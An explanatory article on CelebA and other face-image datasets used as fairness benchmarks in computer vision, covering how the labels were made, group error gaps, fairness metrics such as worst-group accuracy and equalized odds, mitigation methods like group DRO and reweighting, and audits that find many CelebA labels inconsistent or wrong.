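# CelebA and other face-image benchmarks as tests of fairness in computer vision

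## What is CelebA, and why do fairness researchers use it?

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, is a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, including "eyeglasses", "blond hair", "male" and "attractive". Computer scientists at the Chinese University of Hong Kong built it in the mid-2010s to train software that describes faces. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others, later adopted it as a benchmark, meaning a fixed dataset, task and measure for comparing methods. To test a method for making image software fairer, researchers often train a model on CelebA to predict one label, such as "attractive", and then compare the results for men and women.

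### Classifiers, labels and group differences in error

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture as input and returns a category. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing rules for what, say, a smile looks like. They collect many pictures, called the training set, and have people record the right answer for each, called its label. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. Because a classifier can do well on these pictures merely by memorising them, engineers count its errors on a separate test set that plays no part in training. An error is any disagreement with a label, so if an annotator labelled a picture wrongly, a correct answer from the classifier counts as an error.

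The error rate over a whole test set is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a test set has 900 pictures of men and 100 of women, and a classifier gets 18 of the men and 20 of the women wrong. Its overall error rate is only 3.8%, but the rate is 2% for men and 20% for women. That gap of 18 percentage points is a group difference in error.

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made such differences widely known. It audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets were poorly suited to this because most of the people in them were lighter-skinned: 86.2% in Adience and 79.6% in the US government's IJB-A, where only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and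 Sweden, countries they chose for the share of women in parliament and the range of skin colours. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with the first three types counted as lighter and the last three as darker. The gender labels were based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and how the person looked in the photograph. The products' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

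According to *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026), outside audits and the revisions companies then made lowered error rates for darker-skinned women, and the published disparities prompted wider efforts to reduce such gaps.

An audit needs only a test set, but researchers who want to build a fairer classifier also need data to train it on, and 1,270 portraits are far too few for a modern neural network. Each face also needs two kinds of label, a target for the classifier to predict and a sensitive attribute that sorts people into the groups to compare. CelebA was a large collection of faces that already had both kinds of label.

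### What the dataset contains

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) made CelebA to improve automatic descriptions of faces, not to study fairness. Such descriptions help software verify someone's identity or search a photo collection. Most of their paper, *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, is about a pair of neural networks, one that finds the face in a picture and one that describes it. The paper also introduced the dataset, which they said was 20 times larger than the largest public one of its kind. They presented the work at a conference in December 2015, so later authors usually give 2015 as CelebA's date.

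CelebA's photographs come from CelebFaces, an earlier collection for face recognition, and show 10,177 people, with about 20 pictures of each. Each photograph is labeled for 40 attributes. Some describe the shape of a face ("oval face", "pointy nose", "high cheekbones"), some describe hair and beards ("bangs", "goatee", "receding hairline"), and some describe things a person has put on ("heavy makeup", "wearing necktie"). Others include "smiling", "young", "male", "attractive" and "blurry", which describes the photograph more than the person. Every label is a yes or a no, with no option for "cannot tell", and there are a little over eight million labels in all.

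Liu and colleagues divided the images by person. They trained their networks on about 160,000 pictures of 8,000 people, used 20,000 pictures of another thousand people for a second training step, and tested on the last 20,000 pictures, which show a further thousand people. Later users treat the middle part as a validation set, on which they tune their settings. Because no celebrity appears in more than one part, a classifier cannot score well on the test by recognising someone from the training set.

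Some attributes are much easier to predict than others. The original networks matched the labels 87% of the time on average, ranging from 99% for eyeglasses and hats to 66% for "oval face". They matched the "attractive" label 81% of the time, and it remains of middling difficulty. In 2026, Park and He trained an image classifier, a standard network with only its last layer adapted to the task, that matched this label between 77% and 92% of the time, depending on the age and gender group.

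### Who labelled the pictures

In the original CelebA paper, Liu and colleagues write only that the labels came from "a professional labeling company". They do not name the company or report how many annotators it used, what instructions the annotators received, or what happened when two of them disagreed. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, identify this half-sentence as the only description of how the values were produced.

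According to a fuller account of CelebA's labelling, 50 paid annotators, men and women aged 20 to 30 recruited in mainland China, worked over three months. Fairness researchers may have seen this account in *Fairness GAN* (2018), an early IBM paper by Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues on generating fairer image data, which quotes it as a further description of the labelling company. The quotation comes from *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay on automated beauty contests by Böhlen, Chandola and Salunkhe. Their source, cited in a footnote, is about a dozen emails with Ziwei Liu, the dataset's first author, between 9 June and 8 July 2017.

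The account originated with someone in a position to know, but it rests on private correspondence from more than two years after the dataset first appeared, and it reached the fairness literature secondhand. Böhlen and colleagues do not mention a company. The 50 annotators may have been the company's employees, which is how the IBM researchers interpreted the account, but neither text establishes that. If each picture went to a single annotator, each person labelled roughly 4,000 pictures and made roughly 160,000 yes-or-no decisions.

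The choice of annotators matters a good deal for the "attractive" label but hardly at all for "eyeglasses", where only slips of attention should make a difference (and the labels do contain errors). If the account is right, "attractive" records what a few dozen people in their twenties, in one country and over one season, thought of a set of celebrities whose looks and styling Böhlen and colleagues describe as strongly Western. Similarly, the "Male" label records how an annotator classified a face and not, as Park and He stress, the person's own gender identity or biological sex.

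### Why it suited fairness research

Researchers use CelebA partly because it is convenient. On its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the laboratory MMLAB offers the images as a free download for non-commercial research, but warns that it took them from the internet and does not own them. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, includes CelebA in its catalogue of ready-made datasets, so a student can load it with a line or two of code. CelebA's size also made it useful. Thom and Hand, cited by Wu and colleagues, judged that no dataset with attribute labels was big enough to train deep networks well before CelebA and its smaller companion, LFWA. CelebA became the most used research dataset for facial attributes before many people thought of it as a fairness test.

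Researchers also use CelebA because every image has a "Male" label, and measuring a difference between groups requires knowing which group each picture belongs to. CelebA has no label for race, and Park and He caution that nobody has validated its "pale skin" label as a measure of skin tone. When Sattigeri and colleagues wanted to compare lighter and darker faces, as *Gender Shades* had done, they had to look at one picture of each of the 10,177 celebrities and assign a skin type themselves. Few researchers have done this, and fairness tests on CelebA are mostly about gender.

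CelebA's gender label is useful to fairness researchers because the men and women in the dataset differ greatly in other ways. A correlation measures how closely two labels go together, from −1 (they never match) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always match). Across all of CelebA, Park and He found correlations of −0.79 between "Male" and "wearing lipstick", −0.67 between "Male" and "heavy makeup", and 0.33 between "Male" and "wearing necktie".

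The "attractive" label is also unevenly split between images labelled male and not male. In *Through a fair looking-glass*, Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022) found that 67.91% of the images labelled not male in their training set are labelled "attractive", against 27.93% of those labelled male. They drew their own training set of 182,599 images, while the official one has about 160,000, but this makes little difference to the result, since other researchers, working with their own version of the data, also report a gap of 40 points.

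The gap varies across the dataset. Park and He sorted the images into seven bundles by which attributes tend to occur together. In the bundle built around youth, makeup and smiling, 75% of the faces labelled female were also labelled "attractive", compared with 28% of those labelled male. In the bundle built around facial hair, signs of age and heavier build, the rate was lower for women (6%) than for men (10%), though that bundle contains few women. The rate was higher for women in the other five bundles.

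Park and He trained a model to predict CelebA's "attractive" label from the other 39 labels, without any pictures. It was right for 79% of the test images, whereas always answering "yes" would have been right for 51%. This is evidence against an earlier finding by Böhlen and colleagues, who plotted which labels occur together and concluded that "attractive" was largely unrelated to the others.

These ties make CelebA useful for testing fairness. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a classifier to make as few errors as possible on average, regardless of group. If lipstick or a beard helps to predict "attractive", the classifier will learn to use it, and its errors will differ by gender. Sattigeri and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of this kind as a baseline. Its overall error rates were fairly close, at 22% for images labelled not male and 17%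 for those labelled male, but its mistakes tended towards whichever label was more common in each group. Among the people whom annotators had called attractive, it missed 12% of the women and 42% of the men. Among the rest, it wrongly labelled 40% of the women and 9% of the men attractive.

More recently, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) also report this tendency in *FAIRSPLIT*, where standard training on CelebA produced a classifier whose rate of "attractive" answers differed by 52.8 points between men and women, well above the 40-point difference in the labels. This gives researchers a large gap on which to test new bias mitigation methods, which are changes to the data, training or outputs meant to reduce such differences.

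### How common it is

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed papers from seven major conferences and many workshops between 2014 and June 2021. It identified 558 papers on algorithmic fairness, which used 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared only once. CelebA appeared in 16 papers, making it the seventh most used. The two most used were Adult, a table of US census records (118 papers), and COMPAS, a table of US criminal defendants (81). CelebA was the only image collection among the nine datasets that appeared in ten or more papers.

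Only sixteen of the 558 papers, under 3%, used CelebA, but among those that worked with images, no other dataset was nearly as common. The count is probably low, because Fabris and colleagues selected papers by looking for fragments such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title, and much closely related work uses other terms. One example is research on spurious correlations, which are links between the target and some other feature that hold in the training data but that a classifier should not rely on.

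CelebA is still a standard choice five years after that survey's cut-off. In 2026, Park and He described it as central to research on finding and removing bias. The same year, Shkabrii and colleagues at the University of Vienna compared their new method with seven earlier ones on two main datasets, Adult and CelebA. For CelebA, they used "attractive" as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, as the IBM group had done eight years earlier.

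Fairness researchers use CelebA partly out of habit, but also because a new method has to beat older ones, and the older methods' results are on CelebA. Anyone who switches to a different dataset has to rerun all the competitors on it. Shkabrii and colleagues follow the evaluation protocol of an existing benchmark. Rajabi and colleagues adopted the three categories into which a competing group had sorted 26 of the attributes, after leaving out "Male" and the rare ones, so that readers could compare the two sets of results.

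### The other common testbeds

Papers often add one or more of the following image datasets to CelebA.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | More than 20,000 face images | Age, gender, race | Predict age group or gender; compare racial groups |
| FairFace | About 108,000 face images | Age group, gender, seven racial groups | Predict age group or gender; compare by gender or race |
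| LFWA | 13,233 face images of 5,749 people | The same 40 attributes as CelebA | Predict one attribute; compare by "Male" |
| Waterbirds | About 11,800 composite pictures of birds | Type of bird, type of background | Tell waterbirds from land birds on either background |
| CIFAR-10S | 50,000 small training pictures of ten kinds of object | Kind of object, colour or greyscale | Name the object; compare colour with greyscale |

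The exact tasks vary by paper. On UTKFace, Shkabrii and colleagues sort people into three age bands and compare faces labelled White, Black and other. On FairFace, they predict whether someone is at least 30 and compare men with women.

Waterbirds and CIFAR-10S contain no human groups, and their makers created the unwanted link on purpose. In the Waterbirds training set, nearly all the waterbirds appear in front of water and nearly all the land birds in front of land, so a classifier can use the background and still be right most of the time. In CIFAR-10S, five kinds of object appear mostly in colour and the other five mostly in greyscale. Researchers use both datasets to test whether a method breaks a known link whose strength they control.

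Sources disagree about where LFWA's labels came from. LFWA adds 40 attribute labels to Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photographs. Liu and colleagues credit the labels to the company that labelled CelebA. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) says instead that they were generated automatically, by converting existing numerical scores for the older collection into yes-or-no values.

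## How is a fairness method tested on face images?

Researchers test a bias mitigation method on CelebA by training two classifiers on the same photographs, one with standard training and one with the method, and comparing the results for men and women. Papers differ mainly in the label that the classifiers predict and the measure that the researchers report. Three combinations of label and measure are common.

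### The steps of an experiment

The researchers begin by choosing a target and a sensitive attribute, say "blond hair" and "Male". Every image then belongs to one of four groups: blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. ("Women" is shorthand here for images that CelebA labels not male.)

Next they train a baseline. They usually take a network such as ResNet-50, which engineers have already trained to recognise everyday objects, and continue its training on CelebA. A formula called the loss, written ℓ, compares the network's output for a picture with the label and gives a number that is large when the network is confidently wrong. Standard training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to make the average loss over all n training pictures as small as possible:

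$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here x is a picture and y its label. Gender does not appear in the formula.

The researchers then train a classifier with their method, ideally from the same starting network and with no more tuning than the baseline received. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, criticize many papers for comparing new methods with poorly trained baselines.

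Researchers try several settings and save the network at several stages of training, which gives them many candidate models. They pick one by its results on the validation set, and the rule they use can matter as much as the training method. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tested a method that trains without gender labels. On the blond-hair task, its accuracy in the worst-performing group was 81.1% when they picked the model by worst-group validation accuracy, but 40.6% when they picked it by average validation accuracy. So even a method that trains without gender labels needs them on the validation images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared seven training methods on four datasets and also concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

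Tan and colleagues use a more elaborate rule to select models. They plot each candidate baseline by its accuracy on the two groups and keep the one closest to an ideal point, whose coordinates are the best accuracies any candidate reached on each group. For a mitigation method, they choose among the models that beat this baseline on both groups, taking the one with the smallest accuracy gap between them. They accept a model that improves accuracy on the worse-off group but lowers it on the other only if no model beats the baseline on both.

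Finally, the researchers run both classifiers on the test set and compare the results across groups. Most methods do not need a person's gender label to classify their picture. The researchers use that label only afterwards, to sort the answers by group.

### Blond hair, scored by worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the blond-hair test as an example of a spurious correlation, alongside Waterbirds and a dataset of sentence pairs. In CelebA's training set, 24.2% of the women have blond hair but only 2.0% of the men, so about 94% of the blond people are women. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the group sizes in the official split:

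| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the classifier f does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \; \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

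Overall accuracy also depends on the group accuracies, but each one counts in proportion to the size of its group:

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g(f)$$

Blond men appear in 180 of the 19,962 test images, or 0.9%. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have an overall accuracy of 99.1% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Even a program that answered "not blond" for every image would be right 86.7% of the time.

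Real classifiers fall between these extremes. The standard classifier in *Just Train Twice* correctly classified 99.3% of non-blond men, 95.1% of non-blond women, 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, with an average accuracy of 95.6%. With the test counts above, this amounts to roughly 900 errors, including about 480 on non-blond women but only about 95 on blond men. An engineer who cared only about overall accuracy would therefore work on non-blond women rather than blond men.

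Researchers still use this test. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) apply it to a method that retrains only a network's last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses the same four groups to study simple classifiers built on a network's existing features. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) extends the test to vision-language models, which match pictures with written descriptions and can sort faces by hair colour without training on CelebA.

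### "Attractive" or "smiling", scored by parity or equalized odds

When the target is "attractive" or "smiling", researchers more often report a difference between men and women. Write Y for the label, Ŷ for the classifier's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and A for gender. Demographic parity requires the classifier to say yes equally often for both genders:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=\text{man})$$

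Papers report the difference between the two sides of the formula, so zero is ideal. The formula does not include the label Y, so demographic parity conflicts with accuracy whenever the rate of positive labels differs by gender. For "attractive", that rate differs by 40 percentage points between women and men, so a classifier that reproduced every label would also have a 40-point gap.

To close that gap, a classifier would have to contradict at least 17% of the "attractive" labels in the training images. Suppose it calls 68% of both women and men attractive, matching the share of women who have the label. It can agree with every label for women, but it has to call at least 40% of the men attractive against their labels, and men are 42% of the training images. No other shared rate would contradict fewer labels. Whether this disagreement counts as a loss depends on how good the labels are.

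Equalized odds avoids this conflict by comparing only people with the same label:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{woman}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=\text{man}), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of people with the label to whom the classifier assigns it. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of people without the label to whom the classifier assigns it. A classifier that reproduced every label would pass, because its TPR would be 1 and its FPR would be 0 in every group.

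Papers turn these two comparisons into one number in different ways. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression*, take the average of the two gaps:

$$\text{EO}_{\text{mean}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\text{TPR}_w - \text{TPR}_m| + |\text{FPR}_w - \text{FPR}_m|\big)$$

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, a 2024 conference paper, take the larger one:

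$$\text{EO}_{\max} = \max\big(|\text{TPR}_w - \text{TPR}_m|,\; |\text{FPR}_w - \text{FPR}_m|\big)$$

A classifier's fairness score depends on whether one uses the larger of its gaps in true and false positive rates or their average. Zhang and colleagues used "smiling" as the target and trained on 20,000 images, deliberately skewed so that 90% showed smiling women or non-smiling men. They tested on the full official test set. With standard training, the classifier was right for 95.4% of smiling women, 70.1% of smiling men, 81.7% of non-smiling women and 98.6% of non-smiling men. The true positive rates differ by 25.3 points and the false positive rates (18.3% and 1.4%) by 16.9, so the score is 25.3 using the larger gap and 21.1 using the average.

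A third measure, accuracy parity, compares only the share of correct answers for each gender. The same classifier would look nearly fair on this measure. If smiling and non-smiling faces were equally common, it would be right for about 89% of women and 84% of men, because it errs in opposite directions for the two genders and the errors largely cancel. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports an accuracy gap of only 2.0 points for standard training on "smiling", but a gap this small can occur even when the kinds of errors differ more widely between genders.

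Huang and colleagues list an accuracy of 78.4% and an average equalized-odds gap of 41.6 points for an ordinary vision transformer, a common type of image network, on the "attractive" label. Their own method had an accuracy of 83.2% and a gap of 7.0 points. Its demographic parity gap was still 19.8 points, about half the gap in the labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the four groups, rose from 68.7% to 80.5%.

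Researchers need to report some form of accuracy beside a fairness measure, because a classifier that called everybody attractive would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly. Tan and colleagues build this safeguard into a "no-harm" condition. If R is the average error in group a, the new classifier h must do at least as well as the standard one in every group:

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{ERM}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

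### Many attributes at once

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, trained one network to predict all 39 attributes other than "Male". They scored the network on 34 of these, because the other five, such as "goatee" and "mustache", had no examples for some combination of gender and label. On average, 80% of the images with a given attribute show the gender for which it is more common.

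The main measure, average precision, scores a network's ranking of images rather than its yes-or-no answers. For "blond hair", one sorts the test images by the network's score, from most to least confident. For each image of a blond person, one calculates the share of images from the top of the list through that image that show blond people, then averages these shares. A ranking that puts all the blond people first scores 100%.

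Since most blond people in CelebA are women, a network could score well by ranking blond women correctly and blond men badly. Wang and colleagues prevent this by weighting the images that have the attribute. If it appears on N<sub>m</sub> images of men and N<sub>w</sub> of women, the weights are:

$$w_{\text{man}} = \frac{N_m + N_w}{2N_m}, \qquad w_{\text{woman}} = \frac{N_m + N_w}{2N_w}$$

With 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women, each man counts as 7.39 images and each woman as 0.54, which gives each gender a total weight of 1,330. The final score is the mean over the 34 attributes.

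They also report bias amplification, which measures whether the classifier's answers are more lopsided than the labels. If the classifier says yes for P<sub>w</sub> women and P<sub>m</sub> men, the amplification for an attribute more common among women is:

$$\frac{P_w}{P_m + P_w} - \frac{N_w}{N_m + N_w}$$

For an attribute more common among men, the men's counts go in the numerator. Women are 93.2% of the blond people in the test set. With the error rates given above, the standard classifier from *Just Train Twice* would call about 2,690 women and 140 men blond. Women would then be 95.1% of its positive answers, and the amplification would be +0.019. A negative value means that the positive answers are spread more evenly between women and men than the labels are. A classifier could get a negative value without being any better, by calling dark-haired men blond at random, so the measure is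 only informative together with average precision.

### How the methods work

The simplest methods change how often each group appears in training. Subsampling discards pictures until all groups are as small as the smallest, which on the blond-hair task leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 training images. Oversampling keeps every picture but draws those from smaller groups more often. For all four groups to appear equally often, each picture of a blond man must be drawn about 52 times as often as each picture of a non-blond woman. Reweighting has a similar effect because it multiplies the loss on each picture by a weight that is larger for smaller groups.

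These methods are crude but hard to beat. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for subsampling, 84.3% for drawing the groups equally often, and 86.9% for the more complicated group distributionally robust optimisation (described below). The differences were within the margin of error. Repeating a few pictures many times risks making the network memorise them.

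*Just Train Twice* adapts reweighting to training data without gender labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues train a standard classifier briefly, collect the training pictures it gets wrong, and train a second classifier with those pictures repeated many times. The brief training matters because a network that had memorised the training set would make no errors to collect. On CelebA, the errors included 94.7% of the blond men, who were ten times as common among the errors as in the full training set.

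Adversarial methods aim to remove gender from the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes from a picture before the last layer turns them into an answer. The researchers add a second network, the adversary, and train it to predict gender from those features. They train the main network to predict the target well while making the adversary fail. With φ for the part that computes the features, c for the last layer, d for the adversary and λ for the importance of hiding gender, a common form of the objective is:

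$$\min_{\phi,\,c}\; \max_{d}\; \big[\, L_{\text{target}}(\phi, c) - \lambda\, L_{\text{gender}}(\phi, d) \,\big]$$

This approach can remove useful information, because that information often reveals gender too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to assess loan applications without regard to gender. An applicant's work as a nurse suggests that she is a woman, but the bank needs to know her employment history. If it deletes everything that hints at gender, it will judge applications less accurately. On faces, a network that must hide gender may lose details of hair or face shape that it needs to predict the target.

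Another approach is to keep gender in view during training. In what Wang and colleagues call domain-independent training, men and women share one set of features but have separate last layers. Each training picture updates only the last layer for its gender, so neither layer can gain anything by using gender as a clue. For a new picture x, the method adds up the scores s from both layers and picks the answer y with the highest total:

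$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{d} s(y, d, x)$$

Here d runs over the two genders, so the method can be used without knowing the gender of the person in the picture. Adding the two layers' scores also works better than using only the layer for the person's gender, which may have been trained on very few examples of some attributes. On CelebA, weighted precision was 76.3% with both layers and 73.8% with one.

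Other methods add a fairness penalty to the loss. To push a classifier towards demographic parity, for example, researchers can penalise the difference between its average "attractive" score for women and for men:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \lambda\, \big|\bar{s}_w(\theta) - \bar{s}_m(\theta)\big|$$

The penalty uses scores because yes-or-no answers jump from one value to the other, so they don't show which way to adjust the network during training. A larger λ shrinks the gap more but also lowers accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that such penalties can lose their effect in large networks. This could happen with equalized odds because a network that has memorised every training label makes no training errors for either gender, so the penalty is zero even if the network's error rates on new faces differ by gender.

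Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues start from the idea that a classifier should do well whatever mix of groups it meets in future. The worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so the objective becomes:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here L<sub>g</sub> is the average loss over the training pictures in group g.

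The training procedure keeps a weight for each group. For each image it draws, it raises the weight of the image's group by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence during training, whereas ordinary reweighting fixes the weights in advance.

At first, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. With the usual settings, both it and standard training fitted the training set almost perfectly but classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly in the test. A network that has memorised all its training pictures has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large network weights or by stopping training early. With the strong penalty,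 worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for standard training.

After a wider search for good settings, standard training had an average accuracy of 94.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.8%, while group DRO reached 92.9% and 88.9%. Based on the number of test images in each group, group DRO classified at least 74 more blond men correctly than standard training did, but made about 400 more errors overall. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are compared by worst-group or average accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues later got a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% from standard training alone.

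Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, but it can still work when the labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of "Male" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy in the worst-performing of the original four groups fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%.

### Toy images first, faces second

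Many papers try a method on artificial data before using CelebA. In an early example, Wang and colleagues made CIFAR-10S, a set of object images in which each class is split 95 to 5 between colour and greyscale. They tested each classifier on every test image twice, once in colour and once in greyscale.

A classifier trained on this mixture correctly classified 89.0% of the colour test pictures, while one trained only on grey pictures correctly classified 93.0%. The first classifier did worse because it had learned to treat colour as evidence for the five kinds of object that usually appeared in colour.

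Wang and colleagues then compared mitigation methods on CIFAR-10S and repeated the main comparisons on CelebA:

| Training | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CelebA weighted precision | CelebA bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial | about 84% | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Domain-independent | 92.0% | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Adversarial training did worse than the baseline on both CIFAR-10S and CelebA, and domain-independent training did better on both. Wang and colleagues concluded that their findings from the toy data held for faces. But oversampling, which barely helped on CIFAR-10S, was the best method on CelebA, beating their own domain-independent training in both precision and bias amplification. They attribute this to CelebA's size and milder skew, which make memorising the repeated pictures less of a problem. They averaged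 five training runs for CIFAR-10S but not for CelebA, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1.3-point difference in precision is due to chance.

Domain-independent training helped most with the attributes most skewed toward one gender. It improved 24 of the 34 attributes, including every one whose positive training images were at least 80% one gender. For more balanced attributes, splitting the training data between two last layers could hurt performance more than it helped. These results date from 2019. In a larger comparison in 2026, Tan and colleagues found that many mitigation methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned standard classifier.

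## Are the labels and test groups good enough to measure fairness?

All the fairness measures used on CelebA rely on the dataset's labels, so wrong labels distort them. The measures are also less reliable for groups with few pictures, because an accuracy calculated from a few dozen faces can change a good deal by chance. CelebA has both problems, but their severity varies widely by attribute, so a test on "smiling" can be fairly sound while one on "heavy makeup" is nearly useless.

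### Do people agree on the attributes?

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu and colleagues first tested how consistently people can apply CelebA's 40 attributes. Two annotators independently labeled 1,000 randomly chosen images, cropped to the face, for every attribute. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes, including eyeglasses (3 disagreements), hats (14), "mouth slightly open" (17) and "male" (23). They disagreed on 101 images for "blond hair", 141 for "smiling", 299 for "wavy hair", 377 for "attractive" and 512 for "high cheekbones", where coin tosses would have produced about 500 disagreements.

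Some of these disagreements come from loose definitions. All three disagreements about eyeglasses involved glasses pushed up onto the head, and most of those about hats involved items such as scarves and visors. Better instructions would settle these cases, but probably not disagreements about "attractive". About half of CelebA's faces have that label, so random answers would produce about 500 disagreements, and the two annotators had only a quarter fewer.

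A small number of disagreements can be serious when an attribute is rare. CelebA labels about 15% of its images as blond, or 150 in a sample of 1,000. If each annotator also labeled about 150 people blond, 101 disagreements mean that they agreed on only about 100 blond people, and that each labeled about 50 more blond whom the other did not.

These two annotators did not label CelebA, so Wu and colleagues also checked whether the dataset's own labels were consistent. They used a face recognition network to search for nearly identical pictures of the same celebrity, then removed by hand any that were different shots. This left 5,068 pairs, typically one photograph that two websites had published with different brightness or editing. Both copies should have the same labels, but every attribute had some contradictions: 10 for eyeglasses, 12 for "male", 112 for "blond hair", 441 for "wavy hair",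 482 for "attractive" and 860 for "pointy nose".

Rare attributes produce fewer contradictions even when the labels are random, and the paper adjusts for this. If a share p of the images has an attribute, two random labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). With D contradictions among N pairs, the inconsistency is:

$$I = \frac{D}{2p(1-p)\,N}$$

Label inconsistency is scored on a scale where 0 means perfectly consistent labels and 1 means random ones. The scores are 0.005 for "male", 0.077 for "smiling", 0.083 for "blond hair", 0.193 for "attractive" and 0.425 for "pointy nose".

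CelebA's "attractive" labels contradict each other on 9.5% of pairs of duplicate images, whereas two new annotators disagreed on 37.7% of the images they both labelled. Perhaps the same person often labelled both copies, or CelebA's annotators had similar tastes. The original CelebA network matched the "attractive" label 81% of the time, more often than the two new annotators matched each other. This suggests that the network learned the tastes of CelebA's annotators rather than a judgement that people in general share.

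### How many labels are wrong?

Comparing duplicates reveals an error only when the two copies have different labels. To find other errors, Wu and colleagues audited the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, they took at least 500 images that CelebA labels as having it and at least 500 that it labels as lacking it. Two people labelled each image independently and then settled their disagreements. The table gives the share of CelebA's labels that they judged wrong.

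| Attribute | Errors where CelebA says yes | Errors where CelebA says no |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Wearing necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% |
| Gray hair | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Wearing earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% |
| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Wearing hat | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
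| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

In the paper's abstract, the error rate of about 20% for "mouth slightly open" applies to mouths labelled open, but in the detailed results, shown here, it applies to mouths labelled closed. The detailed results are more credible, because the number of open mouths rose from 97,942 to 127,932 when the same researchers corrected the labels.

Some of the error rates may be too high because the auditors saw only cropped faces. CelebA's annotators may have seen whole photographs, so they could have labeled a necklace or tie that the auditors couldn't see. Cropping cannot explain the errors for goatees and beards, though Wu and colleagues note that these attributes are ambiguous when the hair is short.

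Many of these errors are systematic. Only 3.5% of the duplicate pairs have contradictory labels for "mouth slightly open", yet a fifth of the "closed" labels are wrong. If annotators had made random mistakes, they would have labelled the two copies differently much more often. They seem to have applied a different definition of an open mouth fairly consistently.

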